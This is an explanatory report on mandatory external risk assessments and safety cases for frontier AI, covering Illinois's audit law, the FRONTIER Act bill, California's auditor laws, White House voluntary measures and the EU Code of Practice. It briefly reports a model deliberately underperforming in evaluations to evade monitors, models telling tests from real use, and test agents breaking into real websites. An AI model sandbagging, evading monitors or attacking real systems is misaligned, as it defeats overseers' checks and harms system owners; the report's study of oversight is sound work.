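# Mandatory external risk assessments and safety cases for frontier AI

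## What are external risk assessments and safety cases?

External risk assessments and safety cases are two ways to check whether an advanced AI model is safe enough to release. In an external risk assessment, people from outside the company that built the model examine the model and the company for dangers. A safety case is the company's own written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Under the proposal, a company could not release one of the most capable models until outsiders had examined it and the company had written a safety case.

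Governments have begun to support external risk assessments. Nearly 30 countries back a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow such evaluation. The law's thresholds and penalties are still undecided, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

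### Which models, and which harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, but lawmakers and researchers define the category differently. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Mondaq, *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power does. A computation threshold is practical because a developer, the company training the model, can work out whether the model meets it before anyone has tested anything. But the threshold can become outdated, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether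 to change it.

The proposals focus on catastrophic risk. US legislation on frontier AI defines this as the risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Researchers sometimes use a much higher threshold, such as the tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024).

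One such harm is help with biological or chemical weapons. People fear that a model could guide someone without training through steps that used to need an expert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. Another such harm is cyberattack. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model, released on September 3, as "Critical" for hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

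Loss of control, the least familiar of the dangers, occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop it. Nothing catastrophic of this kind has happened, but there have been smaller incidents. Jefferson Public Radio reports that during 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites while undergoing tests of their hacking ability. Australia announced its plan on the day it published the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent that had got into a government health website.

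### How developers judge their own models

Developers currently do most of the risk assessment themselves, starting from a safety framework, which is a published plan for spotting dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. A typical framework uses if-then rules. For example, if tests indicate that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security, restrict access or withhold the model. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and their rules differ considerably. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's "High" risk level meant no release, while xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Few frameworks set numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

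To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer runs model evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse or harmful behaviour, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 essay by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main methods. Automated tests ask the model large sets of questions or have it try to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get the model to give harmful help. Uplift studies compare how well people do with the model and with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies come closest to measuring how much the model helps people in practice, but they take the longest.

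The developer then publishes a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities, tests, safeguards and limitations. System cards disclose a lot but are hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these results depended on Anthropic's internal test set-ups, very large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

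Two decisions from 2026 show how much depends on the company's own judgement. In April Anthropic judged the jump in ability in its Claude Mythos Preview model too large for general release and gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public despite the Critical rating, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it in February, called for halting development at that level until safeguards met a matching standard. OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it. That judgement may well have been right, but a reader of the safety overview has little means of checking it.

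Outsiders take part mostly by invitation. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release, but three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The following month, at the next summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented as a world first. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to name the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments on outside scrutiny are looser. Under the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier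 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks.

Invitations have since become more common. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In September six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised to use independent external auditors, but the accord carries no penalties and sets up no certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

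### Testing, auditing, assessing, permitting

In public debate, the phrase "testing AI before release" often covers four activities that rely on different evidence and can produce different results for the same model.

Testing can show, for instance, whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, but it cannot prove that the model has no dangerous abilities. In 2024, AISI thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. One problem has since become worse, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was acting under instruction in that experiment, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor.

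A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework or the law. Most of the evidence is about the company, such as organisation charts, internal reports and interviews with staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the big accounting firms among the possible reviewers. An audit can be no stricter than the text it checks against. For example, an auditor could hardly find a breach of one company's promise to involve external parties "where appropriate". Because the company's framework promised no more than that, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it a score of zero for outside validation of its risk models.

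An adequacy assessment judges whether the developer's measures are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from compliance. Assessing adequacy is harder than assessing compliance because the assessor has to judge who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards would hold against them, and how much risk is tolerable. The word "audit" does not make this distinction clear. Brundage and colleagues use it for a service that checks a company's claims and also measures its practices against the best in the industry. California's 2026 laws on AI auditors use it only for checks on the controls that state law requires, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and they do not make an audit a condition of doing business.

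An external assessor need not have any part in deciding whether a model may be released. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the White House considered a wider review of new models that would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. A government can also stop a model without any finding about the developer's safety work. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, days after releasing them, because a US export-control directive barred access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 was back by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

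Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. Outside testers give it biology problems and simulated networks to break into, and it stays below every danger threshold in the developer's framework. An auditor then finds in the company's records that staff had been using Heron for six weeks before anyone tested it, although the company had promised in its framework to test models before internal use. The company fails its compliance audit even though Heron's test results are still good.

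The developer then fixes its procedures, and the next audit finds no problems. An adequacy assessor now reviews the framework itself. The framework bases its biology threshold on multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence of whether Heron could coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. It also has no rule for what happens if someone steals a copy of the model and removes its safeguards. The assessor concludes that the measures are inadequate, even though the developer has followed them fully. Unless a law makes release depend on that conclusion, the developer may still release Heron immediately.

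By contrast, a later version, Heron 2, breaks into most of the simulated networks. Because this test result is alarming, the developer offers the model only to a small group of vetted security firms and monitors everything they do, and the assessor judges the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator with the power to refuse approval might still refuse it, perhaps because the government tolerates less risk than the assessor, or because its intelligence services know of an attempt to infiltrate one of those firms.

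### How the two duties fit together

A safety case combines these activities in one procedure. Buhl and colleagues describe how the developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, which might be the company's board or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise.

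That assumption determines whether thin evidence counts for or against release. Suppose the outside testers had three weeks with Heron and found nothing. If testing is the only requirement, the developer can then release the model, whether or not three weeks was long enough. Under a safety case, the developer would have to explain why three weeks of clean results justify confidence, and a weak explanation would count against release. It would also have to defend its framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds, as Heron did, is safe enough. The assessor would challenge the multiple-choice questions at that step. The assessor's job is to question such steps, repeat experiments where possible and look for dangers the developer left out.

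Buhl and colleagues centre safety cases on the decision to deploy a model, but in older industries they cover a longer period. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* describes them as running from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

Strict use of the presumption would restrict the most capable models most. AISI said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, for which loss of control becomes a real risk, because the necessary safety methods were still open research problems. A regulator who applied the presumption strictly would have to refuse such a model until a full safety case was possible. Models have advanced a great deal since 2024, so whether the methods have kept up is now a practical question.

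Either duty can exist without the other. AISI and CAISI have tested models without requiring the developer to write a safety argument, so the testers choose the questions and the developer can later say they chose the wrong ones. A company can also write a safety case for its own board and have its own staff review it, but then nobody independent has tried to refute the argument.

A few existing reviews come close to combining a safety case with an external assessment. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. In March 2026, for example, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The decision to release the model remained with Anthropic.

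## What do laws and agreements require as of December 2026?

No law or agreement now in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to pass an outside assessment before releasing a frontier model. Illinois has the only US law that requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, and its audits begin in January 2028. The EU's code of practice requires evaluation before release, but developers may decline to sign it. The White House relies on voluntary commitments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would add a judgement on whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. None of these instruments requires a full safety case, although the Model Report that developers send to EU regulators has some of the same elements.

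The table compares them. An IVO, or independent verification organization, is an assessor that a government has licensed or certified.

| Instrument | Covers | What outsiders examine, and when | Who examines, with what access | Who reads the result | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from January 2028) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework, every year | An auditor the developer hires; "reasonably necessary" materials | State officials and the public, both in redacted form | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
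| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's own framework, every year | An auditor the developer hires; materials, staff and systems | Commerce Department in full; the public in redacted form | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Whether safety measures are good enough; a report at least every six months | A federally licensed IVO the developer hires; materials, staff and systems | Commerce Department in full; the public in redacted form | Referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent, then a possible suspension order |
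| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Developers of "covered frontier models" | The model, up to 30 days before release | The federal government | The federal government | No published consequence |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Whether the company's own controls work | An external auditor the company picks; no access rules | A committee of the company's board | No set consequence |
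| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (law with a voluntary code) | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | The model's systemic risks, before release | Qualified outside evaluators, with two exemptions | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; an order to restrict or withdraw the model |

California's 2026 laws do not appear in the table because they regulate only auditors.

### Audit clauses that lawmakers dropped

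Before Illinois passed a requirement for outside audits, three bills in California and New York had proposed one. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. In 2025, an earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that clause to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Newsom signed the bill without it. New York's RAISE Act also started with an audit clause and became law without one.

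The requirements that survived in both states are mainly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework must cover the developer's use of outside assessors, but the developer decides how much to use them.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) noted that the law is very similar to the California and New York laws apart from its audit duty.

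The Act's audit duty covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. However, a laboratory with billions in investment but revenue below the threshold could train a model as capable as any other and not be required to have an audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York use the same revenue threshold, but New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs and sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50.

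Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the thresholds if that is later, a developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the developer has written and followed a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, protection of unreleased models against theft, and risks from internal use. The duty to have a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The auditor also checks the other duties in the same part of the Act, such as publishing a report with each new model and sending the state a summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months.

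For Heron, the invented model from the previous section, an Illinois auditor would have to report the six weeks of untested internal use as a material deviation, with the company's explanation and advice on preventing a repeat. The state could fine the company for breaking its own framework. The weak biology threshold would probably pass the audit, because the Act requires the framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds, and a developer that openly relies on multiple-choice questions has done so.

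The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors. An auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. An auditor can still have an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year.

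The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model. An auditor might well argue that logs and test records count as materials, but the Act has no procedure for settling a dispute about what is necessary. The developer may also impose security rules, such as forbidding the auditor to take notes or copies and requiring everything to be read on its premises.

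The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, assess its internal controls, and disclose the methods used, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason. If the two state offices ask for access to the report, they also receive it "with redactions." The Act's audit provisions give officials no right to demand an unredacted report, although the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests. The Attorney General would presumably have to obtain the redacted passages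 through a lawsuit.

Only the Attorney General can sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company can be fined for an underlying breach or for failing to have an audit done, but not for a critical audit alone. For any company that the audit duty covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law gives the Attorney General no power to stop a release.

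A developer could also comply with Illinois law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates. The state may designate one if it requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. No federal measure now in force requires such audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

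The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets cumulative duties for three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an IVO to judge whether its measures are adequate.

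Because the federal thresholds count spending, they would cover some companies that the Illinois thresholds do not. A laboratory with $100 million in sales and $3 billion in development costs would owe a federal audit but not an Illinois one, though a laboratory with no sales would owe neither. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which would be a weakness if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model may then take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

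The compliance audit provisions copy much of the Illinois text, including its rules on payment and financial interests, but differ in several ways. Access extends to "materials, records, personnel, systems", so the auditor could interview staff. The developer must give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. The framework must also meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days of enactment, which gives the auditor a firmer standard to check against than the company's own promises.

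The IVO carries out an adequacy assessment, for which the bill supplies a test. A developer reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its measures are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A simple way to apply this test is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. If an IVO put the chance that Heron 2 would contribute to a $50 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $50 million. With expected benefits of $2 billion, the model would pass, and would keep passing until the chance of disaster reached 1 in 25.

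So the test sets no fixed limit on risk, and a more useful model is allowed to pose more danger. The test is also lopsided, because it weighs anticipated benefits of every kind against only catastrophic harm, regardless of who gains and who bears the danger. The bill does not require expected values, however, and an IVO could reasonably give extra weight to very large losses. Every applicant for an IVO licence must submit its own metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Two IVOs with different approved methods could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

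The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. It also gives IVOs reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

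The IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing how it was addressing the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By day 30 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings with that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

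This calendar is not tied to model releases, so a company could release a new model in the fourth month of a cycle with its own published risk assessments and no new report from the IVO. A plainly bad report would not stop the release either. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain an IVO, withholding access, missing reports or misrepresenting facts. It currently sets no fine for inadequate measures, although the regulations it calls for must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action" and might close that gap.

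If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards fall short "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Serious but less immediate risks stay in the ordinary reporting cycle. After a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order could be narrow, for example covering only certain users or applying only until the developer installs a particular safeguard.

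According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

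The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed it early enough, the Illinois audit requirement could end before anyone had completed an audit under it.

### California

California has begun to license auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a register that anyone selling or carrying out an audit of AI controls that state law requires must be on from January 1, 2029. SB 813 creates an optional higher credential, also called an IVO, for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The federal bill would require the largest developers to work with its IVOs, whereas California's IVOs depend on clients choosing to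 hire them.

The register comes with stricter independence rules than those in Illinois. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not take work where any financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and each report must cover the audit's limitations and whether the client followed its own safety standards. Organisations with the IVO credential must also report each year to the state agency and the legislature on their methods and funding.

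A company has one legal reason to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If someone sues the company over harm that a model caused, the fact that it underwent the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts have not yet said how much weight to give that fact.

SB 813 gave the state until January 1, 2028, to certify IVOs, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, shortened the timetable. It requires the Government Operations Agency to post the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and set up the register of auditors by December 1, 2027. It also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's safety laws. The agency had to consider placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories, having IVOs verify developers' frameworks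 and risk assessments, and requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models.

The group has reported its recommendations in the agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16, which Newsom announced two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the group recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment.

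Under California's proposal, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials receive a redacted version. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California officials might also assign auditors to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report serious incidents, down from 15 days.

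The shutdown power would let officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Another recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. All of this needs legislation, and legislators can propose new bills from December 7. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, it would block much of the programme, because the bill would bar states from legislating on compulsory outside verification, among other subjects.

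### The White House's voluntary measures

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked a Biden order that imposed mandatory requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under the new order, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials reportedly pushed for as few as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

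The review is mainly about hacking. The government wants time to learn which software flaws a model can find and to warn banks, utilities and hospitals before the public can use the model. A month may be enough for that, but it leaves little time for uplift studies, which measure how much a model would help someone make or use weapons. In September the framework for the review was still confidential, so outsiders could not see how the government decides which models to review or how it responds to alarming results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

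The White House Accord followed on September 29. The one-page text describes four layers of control. The developer monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks the same thing, and a committee of independent directors oversees both. The companies do not promise to publish the results. The National Law Review pointed out that the Accord also has no rules on who counts as independent, what an auditor should test, or what the directors must do when the auditor finds a serious problem. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.

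Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. At a December 3 meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

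Auditors will start work a month before the standards are due for the controls they will check. Still, the Accord should place an external auditor in each signatory a year before Illinois requires one. Companies that already work with outside evaluators will find it easy to comply. Because the Accord sets no minimum for access or scope, a brief review by a friendly consultant would satisfy it.

### The European Union

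The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than the US instruments do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act itself does not require outsiders to carry out the evaluation.

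The external evaluation duty comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation duty. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and has not committed to using external evaluators.

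Signatories to the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer", meaning the developer can show that it poses no greater risk of the relevant kind than a model that has already been through the process. This spares developers from repeating outside tests for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The second covers a developer that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead without one if it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the requirement even if every signatory complied with the Code.

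The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the largest Illinois penalty for a first violation. The Commission sent requests for information on August 29.

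### Conditions on release

From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement lists addresses, owners and contact people but contains nothing about safety. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, according to the version of the bill sent from one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly to the other. The FRONTIER Act has a similar registration rule with a penalty of $10,000 a day.

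Signatories to the EU Code commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. External evaluators supply evidence, but the developer makes the judgement. The Commission does not have to approve the model before it goes on the market, though it can disagree with the developer and order the model withdrawn.

Two US bills would have tied release more closely to outside scrutiny. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the yearly auditor would have checked compliance with this and the bill's other rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers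 from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would only have had to submit the model and the information the programme requested, so they could still have released a model that did badly in the tests.

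## What would an external assessment before release involve?

Lawmakers have mostly let assessors choose their own methods, so the best guide to an external assessment is what assessors did in 2025 and 2026. Most of the detailed public accounts are about hacking, where a computer can check whether the model reached its target. Assessments of biological risk follow the same order of steps but depend more on experiments with people.

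### What starts an assessment

A regulator can use a computing threshold, like those in the EU's AI Act and the Illinois law, to trigger an assessment. Assessors have also chosen models by ability. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time.

The developer's own tests can also trigger an external assessment. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, and planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that early results were strong enough that it could not rule this level out. A rule that requires assessment in such cases takes effect before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. But a developer with poor internal tests would have few doubts about its model and could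 avoid assessment, whereas a computing threshold applies however poor the tests are.

The assessor then needs access to the model, and may not get it for reasons unrelated to safety. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review ended. AISI was later able to test the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When it has had access, AISI has worked quickly, studying more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

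### Agreeing which harms to examine

The assessor and the developer next agree which harms to look for and how each might come about, because both affect how the model should be tested. For example, the assessor should test the model with its safeguards on if the worry is that a criminal will use the public product to attack a hospital, but with them off if the worry is that a thief will steal the model and remove them.

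A company can build a model that is good at hacking without trying to, so the developer's intentions are a poor guide to which risks to assess. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it concluded that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who only confirms the company's choices will miss whatever the company overlooked.

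To measure how much a model would help a beginner with biological weapons, an assessor would need to run an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of an attack's core steps. Suppose an assessor recruits 100 beginners for Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, and gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Of the 50 with Heron, 20 finish the steps, compared with 10 of the 50 without it. The success rate has doubled, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from under 3 percentage points to more than 37. The assessor would need many more volunteers to tell a slight effect from a very large one.

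The developer and the assessor also have to agree how the test will run. In July 2026 Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave OpenAI models a hacking exercise in a simulated environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the environment to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. In response, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and its assessors agree on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, password handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

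Outsiders seldom learn how long these negotiations take or what a developer refused. Brundage and colleagues point out that the contracts are usually private and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. An assessor needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal to attempt an attack doesn't show whether the model could carry one out. The assessor also needs software that lets the model run commands and keep notes, staff who can tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the task was badly worded, and a budget for long runs.

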